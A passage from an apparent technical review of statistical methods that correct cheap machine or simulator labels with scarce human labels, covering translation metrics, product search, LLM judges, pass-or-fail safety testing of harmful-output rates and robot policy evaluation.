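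The best metric also varies by language. CometKiwi saved more than any other metric on English–Chinese but very little on Czech–Ukrainian. An evaluator working in a new language would therefore want to measure the ratio first, which takes a fair number of human scores. With only 20 rated texts, a metric unrelated to quality would appear to save about 5% by chance, because the expected squared correlation between two unrelated variables is 1/(n − 1) for normally distributed scores. The best metrics save only 9 to 19%, so such a small sample could easily favour the wrong one.

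### Metrics that disagree with people

A metric that tends to score the worse translation higher can still reduce the number of human scores needed, because its weight λ is then negative. If such a metric gives system A a larger advantage on the unrated texts than on the rated ones, people would probably like A less on the unrated texts, so the negative weight lowers A's estimated lead. A correlation of −0.5 reduces the number of human scores needed by 25%, the same as a correlation of 0.5.

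None of the WMT metrics came close to this. On English–German, the metric REUSE ranked systems largely backwards, with a correlation of −0.65 between its average scores and people's. Its correlation with human score differences on individual texts was only about −0.07, and it saved 0.8%. The saving was also below 1% in the other four cases where a metric's system averages correlated negatively with people's. On Japanese–English, prismSrc had a correlation of −0.77 for system averages but about 0.03 for differences on individual texts. A metric can evidently rank whole systems backwards even when its scores give almost no indication of which translation of a given text people prefer.

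### Same texts or different texts

In a paired design, people rate both systems' translations of the same texts. In an unpaired design, they rate each system on different texts. Both designs can use the same number of human scores, but pairing usually gives a more precise comparison, because a difficult text tends to lower both systems' scores and the effect cancels in the difference. Gao and colleagues calculated how much the variance would increase, on average, if the evaluator gave up pairing:

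| Dataset | Increase with human scores alone | Increase with corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 128% | 111% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 181% | 167% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 128% | 102% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 16% | 11% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 18% | 12% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 56% | 33% |

Pairing often saved far more human scores than the metrics did. On English–German, an unpaired comparison would need about 2.3 times as many scores, so pairing saves about 56%, compared with 15.5% for the best metric. The two savings are closer on the 2023 datasets, where raters scored each translation from 0 to 100, than on the 2022 datasets, where they marked and weighted individual errors.

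Corrected scores benefit less from pairing because metrics predict individual scores better than differences between systems. On Chinese–English, the average correlation was 0.34 with each system's own scores but 0.17 with the differences. Even so, the paired design was at least as good for nearly every combination of metric and systems, and Gao and colleagues recommend it whenever it is feasible. Their results also suggest that a metric better at telling apart two translations of the same text would save more human scores, even if it was no better at recognising difficult texts.

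### A safer test for small samples

With few human scores, a corrected comparison can too often find a difference between equally good systems. Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of equally good systems, because two real systems are rarely exactly equal, and set the tests to give false positives 5% of the time. With 20 rated texts, the corrected test based on a normal approximation gave false positives in 7 to 12% of trials. The same kind of test on human scores alone never had a false positive rate above 6%.

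The false-positive rate was higher with better metrics. For normally distributed scores, it was 7.2% when the metric had a correlation of 0.3 with human score differences and 10.4% when the correlation was 0.7. Using the true variances and covariance instead of estimates reduced the rate to between 4 and 5%. The high rates were therefore mainly due to the difficulty of estimating these quantities from 20 texts, which affects any corrected estimate with so few reference labels.

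Their permutation test, which flips the signs of human and metric differences together, kept the false positive rate between 4.8 and 5.1%. It estimates λ again after every round of flips, so the comparison accounts for the uncertainty in λ. It also subtracts the metric's average difference before flipping any signs, because a metric biased towards one system would otherwise make the test too cautious. The permutation test detects real differences somewhat less often than the normal test, especially in small samples, but part of the normal test's apparent advantage in small samples comes from its excess of false positives.

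### From products to queries in search

Precision@4 scores a whole query by the share of relevant results among its first four, but people and language-model judges label individual products. Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, therefore average the judge's probabilities of relevance for the top four products. They prompt a language model to label each product relevant or irrelevant and to rate its confidence with a phrase, from "About Even" to "Almost Certain". They convert the phrase to a number between 0.5 and 1, and subtract it from 1 if the label is "irrelevant".

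If the judge's four probabilities average 0.70 and people label three of the four products relevant (0.75), the judge's estimate for this query is 0.05 too low. The usual correction averages these errors over the n labelled queries.

Divekar and Majumder tested machine-labelled evaluation on ESCI, a public Amazon dataset of difficult product searches. They kept products labelled as exact matches or irrelevant and dropped substitutes and complementary products, which probably made labelling easier for the models. With 30 labelled queries, human labels alone gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. In Divekar's later summary of the work, adding 60,000 queries labelled by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, and using the smaller Claude 3 Haiku instead reduced it to 3.86. These reductions correspond to needing 38% and 25% fewer human-labelled queries, respectively. Sonnet's labels cost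 $946 and Haiku's cost $79.

The savings are uncertain because the published figures conflict. One table in *PRECISE* gives Sonnet a standard error of 3.45 with 300 machine-labelled queries, 3.67 with 3,000 and 4.45 with 60,000. The last figure would mean no saving with the largest pool. In theory, adding machine labels should not make the estimate less precise. The experiment used only 50 random draws, so each standard error is uncertain by about 10%, but that does not easily explain a rise from 3.45 to 4.45.

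They calibrated the judge by adjusting its probabilities to fit the human-labelled queries, which may also introduce bias. If the same queries also supply the correction, the correction will be too small, as happens when an evaluator improves a judge's prompt on the labelled items. Fifty draws could not reveal a modest bias of this kind, since even the estimates from human labels alone, which are unbiased, averaged 1.04 points away from the true value.

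Divekar and Majumder also used the method to make a real decision. An Amazon shopping service in India received many queries that mixed English with Hindi in Latin script, and its developers wanted a language model to rewrite them before the search. They compared the existing system with two rewriting prompts. One translated the queries and fixed mistakes, and the other also preserved Indian terms such as "kurti" that appear in the product catalogue. They had 100 human-labelled queries, which took two hours of expert time to label, and 8,400 with only machine labels.

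The judge's uncorrected scores were too high for all three versions and could not distinguish between them. The simpler prompt ranked first on the corrected scores and raised daily sales by about 4% in a live test with customers. This is useful evidence that a corrected estimate can support a product decision, though it covers only one. It does not show how much the machine labels contributed, because the simpler prompt also beat the existing system on the human labels alone, with 65.7% of its top four results relevant compared with 61.1%.

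### Question answering with retrieved documents

ARES, a 2023 system for evaluating models that answer questions from retrieved documents, fine-tunes small language models on synthetic examples to act as judges. The judges check whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, and whether the answer is faithful to that text and addresses the question. ARES then uses a few hundred human labels to correct the judges' average scores.

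A judge may be much more reliable on some questions than on others. Stratified PPI, which Fisch, Maynez and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects the judge separately within each group of items, using a different weight λ for each, then averages the results in proportion to the size of each group. If a judge is accurate on short factual answers but close to guessing on long ones, the method can give its scores a large weight for the short answers and almost none for the long ones. The evaluator can also collect more human labels in the groups where the judge is less reliable.

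### Accuracy at each level of difficulty

Stratified PPI still produces a single overall score. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, instead estimate how a model's accuracy changes with some property of the question, such as its difficulty or length. Their method, LACE, uses six machine signals for each answer:

- a judge's score, averaged over three versions of the prompt
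- the outcomes of three comparisons with answers from other models
- the model's stated confidence in its own answer
- the amount by which the judge's score varied between prompts

For each level of difficulty, LACE gives nearby questions more weight and calculates

estimate = (average reference score) + Σ weight × (signal's average on all questions − signal's average on labelled questions)

The sum runs over the six signals. Suppose a model solves 40% of the labelled problems around difficulty level 5. The judge's average score is 0.50 on the labelled problems and 0.56 on all problems around that level, so the labelled ones were slightly harder than average. If the judge's signal has a weight of 0.5, it raises the estimate to 43%. LACE fits the six weights separately at each level, so a signal can count for a lot on hard problems and little on easy ones. The savings formula still applies,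 with ρ² replaced by the share of variation that the six signals together explain at that level.

Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge. The models under test were Claude Haiku 3, Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B, and the judge was the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. They kept 50, 100 or 200 reference labels and repeated each draw 100 times. The table shows how many times lower each method's mean squared error was than that of reference labels alone, averaged over all settings:

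| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Stratified PPI, adapted to this task | 0.79-fold |
| LACE with only the judge's score | 1.05-fold |
| Usual correction of one prediction built from all six signals | 1.25-fold |
| All six signals, with the same weights at every level | 1.57-fold |
| Prediction from all six signals, uncorrected | 2.65-fold |
| LACE with all six signals | 5.53-fold |

A value below 1 means that the method increased the error. The original stratified PPI method estimates an overall average. Here it was used to estimate a curve from five groups, some with very few labels, so this result is not a fair test of the original method.

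LACE had the lowest error in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of labels. However, the 5.53-fold figure is not directly comparable with the gains in other studies, because Zhang and colleagues measured error against the model's accuracy on the particular 500 questions used. If the aim is instead to estimate accuracy on questions of that kind in general, the effective sample size cannot exceed 500, so labelling 200 questions can give at most a 2.5-fold gain. For that aim, their results imply gains of very roughly fourfold with 50 labels, threefold with 100 and twofold with 200.

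Those would still be large gains, and their source is unclear. The usual correction had the same six signals but reduced the error only 1.25-fold. Refitting the weights at each level may explain the difference, but 50 labels provide little data for fitting six weights at each level. The result needs independent replication before evaluators rely on gains of this size.

### Which machine labels save the most

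The table below gives the results as the share of reference labels saved. It includes the savings that Zhou and colleagues measured on chatbot votes, and the savings on summaries and answers to search questions from Chaganty and colleagues' 2018 study.

| Task | Machine labels | Reference labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | BLEU | 0.3–4% |
| Translation | GEMBA, a language-model judge | 6–9% |
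| Translation | Best trained metric for each language pair | 9–19% |
| Summaries and search answers | Automatic metrics of 2018 | 7–13% |
| Chatbot votes | GPT-4 | 12% |
| Chatbot votes | Reward model fine-tuned on votes | 25% |
| Product search | Claude 3 Haiku | 25% |
| Product search | Claude 3 Sonnet | 38%, with conflicting figures |
| Accuracy by difficulty or length | Claude Opus 4.6 score alone | 5% |
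| Accuracy by difficulty or length | Six signals combined | 82%, on the same 500 questions |

Language-model judges usually save more human labelling than metrics that count shared words, but less than models trained on human judgments of the same task. On all three translation datasets that included both GEMBA and BLEU, GEMBA beat BLEU but did worse than COMET, MetricX and BLEURT, though chrF did slightly better than GEMBA on Czech–Ukrainian. On chatbot votes, a fine-tuned reward model saved about twice as much labelling as GPT-4. The GEMBA results date from 2023 and 2024, so a current model might do better.

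Search is a partial exception. Divekar and Majumder found that Claude's stated confidence separated relevant from irrelevant products better than an off-the-shelf ranking model's scores. They did not fine-tune the ranking model on their own relevance labels, so the comparison does not show that language models would beat a fine-tuned one.

The task matters as much as the type of annotator. Whether a product is an exact match or a maths answer is correct is largely a matter of fact, so a strong judge can predict most reference labels. Translation scores and chatbot votes depend partly on who gave them, and no annotator can predict that part. The difference between two translations' scores contains the noise from both ratings, which helps explain why even the best trained metric saves less than a fifth of the human work.

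## Pass-or-fail decisions about safety and reliability

A safety evaluation often ends in a decision, for example to release a model only if fewer than 10% of its answers are harmful. If a model's true failure rate is exactly 10%, an unbiased estimate falls below 10% about half the time, so an evaluator who relied on the estimate alone would pass about half of such models. In a statistical test, the evaluator therefore assumes that the model is at or over the limit, and passes it only if the data would be surprising in that case. The evaluator fixes the acceptable chance of a wrong pass in advance, often at 5%.

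Because of this caution, many acceptable models fail. With 200 human-labelled answers and a 10% limit, the usual test passes a model only if at most 13 answers are harmful. A model with a true failure rate of 8% passes only about a quarter of the time. Machine labels mainly help by letting acceptable models pass with fewer human labels, while keeping the chance of a wrong pass the same.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

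Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model judges. It needs the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The judge's overall flag rate mixes the two, and solving for the failure rate gives

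failure rate = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 answers from a model as harmful. People label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same model, and find 20 harmful and 180 harmless. The judge flags 18 of the harmful answers (a true positive rate of 90%) and 9 of the harmless ones (a false positive rate of 5%). Corrected for these errors, the estimated failure rate is (12 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 8.2%.

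On the same data, PPI lowers the 10% failure rate on the labelled answers, because the judge flags 13.5% of them but only 12% of the others. Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate has the same form, with the weight λ fixed at 1/(TPR − FPR):

| Method | λ | Estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 0 | 10.0% | 200 |
| PPI with best λ | 0.64 | 9.0% | about 440 |
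| PPI with full weight | 1 | 8.5% | about 320 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.18 | 8.2% | about 240 |

As the judge gets worse, the best λ approaches zero, but Rogan-Gladen's λ grows without limit. With a random labelled sample and unlimited machine labels, the variance formulas imply that Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, PPI++ had its largest advantage over Rogan-Gladen when the judge was poor.

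Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on MMLU-Pro shows the same pattern. Here are the widths of the intervals for the difference in accuracy, with the same number of reference labels for both methods:

| Subject and judge | TPR − FPR for the two models | Interval width, Rogan-Gladen | Interval width, PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 and 0.67 | 16 points | 8 points |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 and 0.52 | 26 points | 8 points |
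| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 and 0.53 | 99 points | 10 points |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 and 0.38 | 116 points | 11 points |

On maths, the intervals from PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen both contained the true difference. On biology, PPI++'s intervals were narrow but missed the true difference, and Rogan-Gladen's were too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR) with a confidence interval, and making weaker claims when TPR − FPR is low.

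A practical advantage of Rogan-Gladen is that it needs only the two rates, so the labelled answers do not have to be a random sample and an evaluator can collect extra harmful ones. These must still resemble the harmful answers that the model under test gives, so reusing another model's rates is risky. Collecting extra harmful answers may also add little precision. In the example above, the best split of 200 labels is about 27 harmful and 173 harmless answers, barely different from the split in the random sample.

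The formula gives a negative failure rate whenever the judge flags a smaller share of answers than its estimated FPR. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. It estimated an FPR of 3.2% from three mistakes on 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. It also replaced negative estimates with zero, which in a safety test could make a harmful model look perfectly safe.

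*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch from deployed transaction agents in which the judge reported no defects and human review confirmed 23. Correcting the judge's flag rate for its true and false positive rates could not have helped, because when the flag rate is zero, the corrected estimate is never positive for a judge that does better than chance.

### Testing a failure rate against a limit

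Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the Rogan-Gladen formula into a pass-or-fail test. Their method translates the limit on the failure rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate:

1. Estimate TPR and FPR from the human-labelled answers.
2. Calculate the flag rate expected from a model exactly at the limit. In the example above, a 10% limit becomes 5 + 0.85 × 10 = 13.5%.
3. Subtract a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors, which allows for uncertainty in the flag rate, TPR and FPR. Here the margin is 2.7 points.
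4. Pass the model if the judge flags less than the result, 10.8%.

The judge flagged 12%, so the model does not pass, even though its estimated failure rate of 8.2% is under the limit. If the evaluator knew the judge's true and false positive rates exactly, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating these rates the "Oracle Gap". More machine labels cannot close this gap, because it comes from the small number of human labels.

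The paper also derives when the test passes good models more often than a test using human labels alone. For a model with a 15% failure rate and a 25% limit, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers meets the condition, but 90% is too low. When the failure rate is close to the limit, ρ² must again exceed one half.

The experiments used three public datasets, with judges ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters:

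| Dataset | Model under test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, online comments | Qwen2.5 0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B | Misclassifying a comment as toxic or not |
| Hate Speech Offensive, tweets | Qwen2.5 0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B | Misclassifying a tweet as hate speech or not |
| SafeRLHF, prompts and answers | Alpaca 7B | Giving an unsafe answer |

Feng and colleagues redrew the labelled and unlabelled items 1,000 times for each setting. All the methods wrongly passed models at about the intended 5% rate. With good judges, the new test passed acceptable models considerably more often than a test using human labels alone. PPI usually did better than the new test, especially with poor judges. The researchers accept their test's lower power because an evaluator can use it to see how the judge errs and choose a better one.

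In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, the test also kept wrong passes below 5% when the judge flagged most harmless answers. But by the time the judge's false positive rate (FPR) reached 50%, the test passed good models no more often than a test using only human labels.

In one of their worked cases, a tweet classifier with a true error rate of 41% passed a test it should have failed, since the limit was 30%. People labelled 25 tweets, and the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 that the classifier had got right, a false positive rate (FPR) of 53%. In three other draws of 25 tweets, the same judge's estimated FPR was 0%, 8% and 16%. The inflated estimate raised the cut-off so far that the classifier passed with a flag rate of 44.7%. With these numbers, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a failure rate of −17%, so checking for impossible estimates would have exposed the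 problem.

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong pass is at most 5% plus a term that shrinks as the samples grow. They call this a finite-sample guarantee but do not say how large the term is, and they acknowledge that the normal approximation may be inaccurate with very few labels or rare failures.

### Bounding the judge's error rates

An evaluator may be able to narrow the Oracle Gap by ruling out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* finds the failure rate, TPR and FPR that together best explain all the human and machine labels. Without restrictions on TPR and FPR, this method is as precise as tuned PPI in large samples. Restricting them to plausible ranges calculated from the human labels improves its precision. For instance, if the judge flags 18 of 20 harmful answers, the TPR is restricted to between about 78% and 94%.

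On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as adding 10% more human labels would. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced the error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and just over 30% on SafeRLHF. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

The bounds introduce some bias. If they are fixed and wrong, the bias remains however many labels the evaluator adds, so methods without bounds eventually become more accurate. An FPR that is too high makes the model look safer than it is. At a failure rate of 1%, an error in the FPR causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the TPR. The study measured the accuracy of estimates, not how often they would lead to wrong passes, so its results do not show that the bounds are safe to use in a pass-or-fail test. Feng and colleagues,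 who ran separate trials of bounds, warn that wrong bounds can raise the rate of wrong passes.

### A test that works like a bet

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, avoid the normal approximation altogether. Their method, R-AutoEval+, treats evidence as winnings from bets that the model is under the limit, much like the rule for stopping votes between two chatbots. It works like this:

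1. Divide an imaginary 1 dollar equally among ten bettors. Each has a fixed weight λ for machine labels, from 0 for the first bettor to 1 for the last.
2. Take one reference-labelled item and a few items with only machine labels. For each bettor, calculate a corrected score q = λ × (average machine score on the extra items) + Y − λf, where Y and f are 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply each bettor's money by 1 − s(q − α), where α is the limit and s is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the item. The bettor gains when q is below the limit and loses when it is above.
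4. Repeat with new items, and pass the model if the total ever reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong pass.

If the model is over the limit, q is also over the limit on average, whatever the bettor's λ, so no betting strategy has a positive expected profit. The chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 10 is at most 10%. This first guarantee, reliability, holds for any number of labels and any judge.

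With a 10% limit and s = 1, the bettor who ignores machine labels gains 10% of their current money on each acceptable answer and loses 90% of it on each failure. Starting with the whole dollar, this bettor would have more than 10 dollars after 25 acceptable answers in a row.

The other bettors make the test adaptive. Those whose λ suits the judge end up with most of the money, so nobody has to choose λ in advance. In a simulation with a 10% failure rate and a 12% limit, most of the money went to bettors with λ near 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time. That λ fell to 0.5 when the judge was right 90% of the time, and to 0 at 70%.

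The second guarantee is efficiency. Park and colleagues prove that R-AutoEval+ needs no more reference labels on average than either a betting test that ignores machine labels or one that gives them full weight. The proof holds only for very small δ, because dividing the money among bettors can increase the number of labels needed. If the judge is useless and only the first bettor makes money, that bettor has to turn 10 cents into 10 dollars, which takes 49 acceptable answers in a row instead of 25. This increase matters less as δ shrinks and the target rises.

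In the main experiment, the task was to find the most compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost at most 10% of its performance on the question-answering dataset TriviaQA. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge, and δ was 10%. Picking a version by its average score, from either people or the judge, could lead to losses above the limit, but all the betting tests stayed within it. With 100 to 300 reference labels, R-AutoEval+ found smaller acceptable versions than the other two tests when the judge was good. When the researchers degraded the judge by compressing it heavily, R-AutoEval+ did about as well as reference labels alone. A second dataset, CoQA, showed the same trend.

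A second experiment used 200 reference labels to look for the shortest of 25 prompt templates that met an accuracy target. Testing 25 candidates gives 25 chances of a wrong pass, so each test used δ/25 and had to reach 250 dollars. R-AutoEval+ again chose shorter templates than the other tests. Both experiments concern reliability and involved no harmful output.

### When failures are rare

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and a judge is right 95% of the time on harmful and harmless answers alike. In 10,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 16% of the flagged answers are harmful. The ρ² is about 0.14, which limits the gain to 1.17-fold, so even with unlimited machine labels, 86 human labels would give only the same precision as 100 human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would have about six times the variance of an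 estimate from the human labels alone.

Here is the largest gain from PPI for this judge and two better ones:

| Failure rate | TPR 95%, FPR 5% | TPR 100%, FPR 5% | TPR 95%, FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5-fold | 2.9-fold | 15-fold |
| 1% | 1.17-fold | 1.19-fold | 7.1-fold |
| 0.1% | 1.02-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.9-fold |

When failures are rare, catching every harmful answer barely improves a judge's estimate of the failure rate, because false alarms still far outnumber the real failures. The judge needs a false positive rate well below the failure rate, and confirming this takes many labelled harmless answers.

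Small samples create a more serious problem. If a model fails 1% of the time, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The evaluator then cannot estimate the TPR. Power tuning sets λ to zero, and the estimated failure rate and its standard error are both zero. The form of the PPI++ test that Feng and colleagues use would then pass the model at any limit. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass a limit of 0.5% more than a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

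Exact tests avoid this error but need more labels. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts with no harmful outputs. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight public test suites reviewed. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 73% chance of producing no harmful outputs on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. R-AutoEval+ remains valid at such low rates, but if it ignored the machine labels, it would also need at least 299 acceptable answers to rule out a 1% rate.

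A judge can help more if it is used to choose which answers people read. With the 95% judge and a 1% failure rate, splitting the human labels evenly between flagged and unflagged answers would estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 5.3 times as many random labels. This helps much less with guaranteeing that the failure rate is below a given limit. If people read 150 unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, they have shown only that the failure rate among unflagged answers is below 2%.

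People could read far fewer answers if the evaluator trusted the judge's TPR. If the judge were known to catch 95% of harmful answers, people could check only the ones it flagged. In a sample of 314 answers, they would read only about 16, and finding no real harm in those would rule out a 1% failure rate. But the TPR has to hold for the harmful answers that this particular model gives. At a 1% failure rate, people would have to read about 2,000 randomly sampled answers to find just 20 harmful ones.

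Limiting the judge's errors does not solve the problem either. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets a judge refer uncertain cases to people, so that its error rate on the remaining cases stays below a chosen level with high probability. If that level is 5% and the judge marks 1% of the remaining cases as failures, up to 6% of them could be failures.

Some researchers instead measure failures under conditions where they are more common, then calculate the rate under normal conditions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) takes this approach because otherwise halving the failure rate doubles the number of labels needed for the same relative precision. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also aims to estimate how often models produce harmful outputs that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. It uses a language-model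 judge to recognise these outputs, and lists the judge's mistakes as a remaining source of error.

### Which safety properties have been tested

Of the tests on real data described here, only those on SafeRLHF measure how often a model gives harmful answers. They used Alpaca 7B, a 2023 model. The judge's instructions covered 19 kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and cybercrime, but the tests combined them into a single label, safe or unsafe, so the results do not show whether the correction works for each kind. A model could also pass an overall limit while failing badly on a rare but serious kind of harm.

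The Jigsaw and tweet experiments test whether a model can recognise harmful content. A model that is good at spotting toxic comments may still write them. None of these studies tests corrected estimates of deception, dangerous capabilities or harmful actions by AI agents.

Low failure rates have also had little testing. Feng and colleagues simulated failure rates as low as 1%, but they set the limit at 25%, which a model with a 1% failure rate passes easily. On real data, they varied the limit from 1% to 99%, but each model's failure rate stayed fixed. The rate was 41% for the tweet classifier in their worked cases. These experiments do not show whether the tests would reliably catch a model with a 2% failure rate when the limit is 1%.

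Safety labels are also partly a matter of opinion. Feng and colleagues note that their test assumes one correct label per answer, although people often disagree about what is unsafe. If the human labellers consistently overlook some kind of harm, a model can produce it often and still pass.

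## Physical trials of robots paired with simulation

People can usually see whether a robot's attempt succeeded, and the main expense is running it. A physical trial therefore supplies the reference label, and a simulator replaces the annotator model. The simulator runs the same policy (the program that turns camera images into movements) in a virtual copy of the scene. The evaluator runs n scenes both physically and in simulation, and N more in simulation only.

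Individual results are harder to predict with a simulator than with a chatbot judge. The judge evaluates the same answer that people read, while the simulator produces a new attempt that can differ from the real one because of lighting, friction or chance.

### The SureSim experiment

Badithela and colleagues tested their method, SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to turn a photograph of each into a 3D model. They evaluated a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and π0, a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects. They wanted to know how well each policy would handle the wider range of objects.

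A physical trial scored 0 for no grasp, 0.25 if the object slipped, 0.5 for a successful grasp, 0.75 if only the release failed and 1 for complete success. Simulated trials scored only 0, 0.5 or 1. To make the simulator a better predictor, the experimenters gave the physical and simulated versions of a trial the same random seed. They also averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions around each real starting point.

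They then drew 60 paired items at random, added as many as 700 simulated objects for the diffusion policy or about 2,100 for π0, and repeated the draw 100 times. For the diffusion policy, an item was one object, with its score averaged over five starting positions, so 60 items required 300 physical attempts. For π0, an item was one object in one position.

| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
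|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Average simulated score, same objects | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Average simulated score, extra objects | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between real and simulated scores | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

In the third case, SureSim did worse than real trials alone. It gives the simulator full weight (λ = 1), and the difference between real and simulated scores had twice the variance of the real scores. Power tuning would have set the weight close to zero and avoided most of the loss.

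### Why the savings fell short of the formula

For the diffusion policy, the savings formula predicts that 60 paired items are worth about 115 real ones. The measured gain was smaller. The 90% interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, as it would with about 82 real items.

Fixing the weight at λ = 1 explains little of the shortfall, since the published variances still imply an effective sample size of about 108 at that weight. Most of the shortfall comes from the finite-sample guarantee. SureSim's intervals use a betting method that is valid for any number of trials, while the savings formula is based on variance. A normal approximation with the same variances would give interval widths of about 0.137 for real trials alone and 0.102 for the corrected estimate. The guarantee therefore widens the real-only interval by 37% and the corrected one by 57%.

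The corrected interval is affected more because its data could, in principle, be much more extreme. SureSim averages one number per object. For a paired object, this number is the simulated score plus (n + N)/n times the difference between the real and simulated scores. With 700 extra objects, the multiplier is 12.7, so the number could be anywhere from about −13 to 14, while a real score lies between 0 and 1. The betting method adapts to the variance it observes, but it must still allow for rare extreme values that are absent from the sample.

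### What the simulator predicted

The two π0 experiments differ only in whether they include a fourth, harder starting position. If the four positions were equally common, the averages in the table imply that π0 scored about 0.35 from the fourth position in reality and 0.48 in simulation. Including this position appears to account for nearly all of the 0.59 correlation. The simulation reproduced the position's difficulty, but its scores barely predicted which objects would cause trouble.

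An evaluator who knew which position was hard could have used that knowledge without a simulator by testing 15 objects from each position. By a rough calculation from the published variances, those 60 trials would give about as precise an estimate as 130 randomly chosen ones, compared with about 90 for the simulator under the savings formula. Evaluators should therefore compare a simulator with a well-designed set of real trials as well as with a random one.

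In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied object position, table height and camera viewpoint. They fitted a model that predicts a policy's score in each configuration, and ran each new trial where it would be most informative. In 2,331 physical trials over three tasks, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with random testing. They aimed to map performance across all configurations, so this saving is not directly comparable with SureSim's.

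### Simulated objects from another source

SureSim's guarantee requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones, but Badithela and colleagues took them from RoboCASA, a repository of 3D models that includes computer-generated objects. They removed types with no real counterpart, such as plates. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed to sample from.

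The mismatch seems to have affected the results. In the four-position experiment, π0's simulated score averaged 0.82 on the real objects' models and 0.77 on the extra ones. At full weight, this difference lowers the corrected estimate to about 0.78, while the average real score was 0.83. If the 120 real objects define the population of interest, the estimate is almost 5 points too low. For the diffusion policy, the same calculation gives an error of just over 1 point. The confidence intervals do not account for either error.

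*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) avoids this problem by having the evaluator sample all the environments from one population and pick a random subset for physical trials. It builds the simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from images.

### Driving and walking

The largest reported savings in real trials come from driving. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared real runs of a driving policy with runs of the same policy in a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For 138 drives through intersections, the correlation between real and simulated distance to the nearest vehicle was 0.995. Adding 781 simulated drives cut the variance of the estimate by 83%, giving the same precision as 807 real drives. On curvy roads, adding 423 simulated drives to 75 pairs of real and simulated drives cut the variance by 70%.

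Such a high correlation is probably easier to reach here than in grasping. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on the other cars' positions, which the simulator copies from the recording. Distance also changes gradually, whereas whether a gripper holds an object can depend on a few millimetres.

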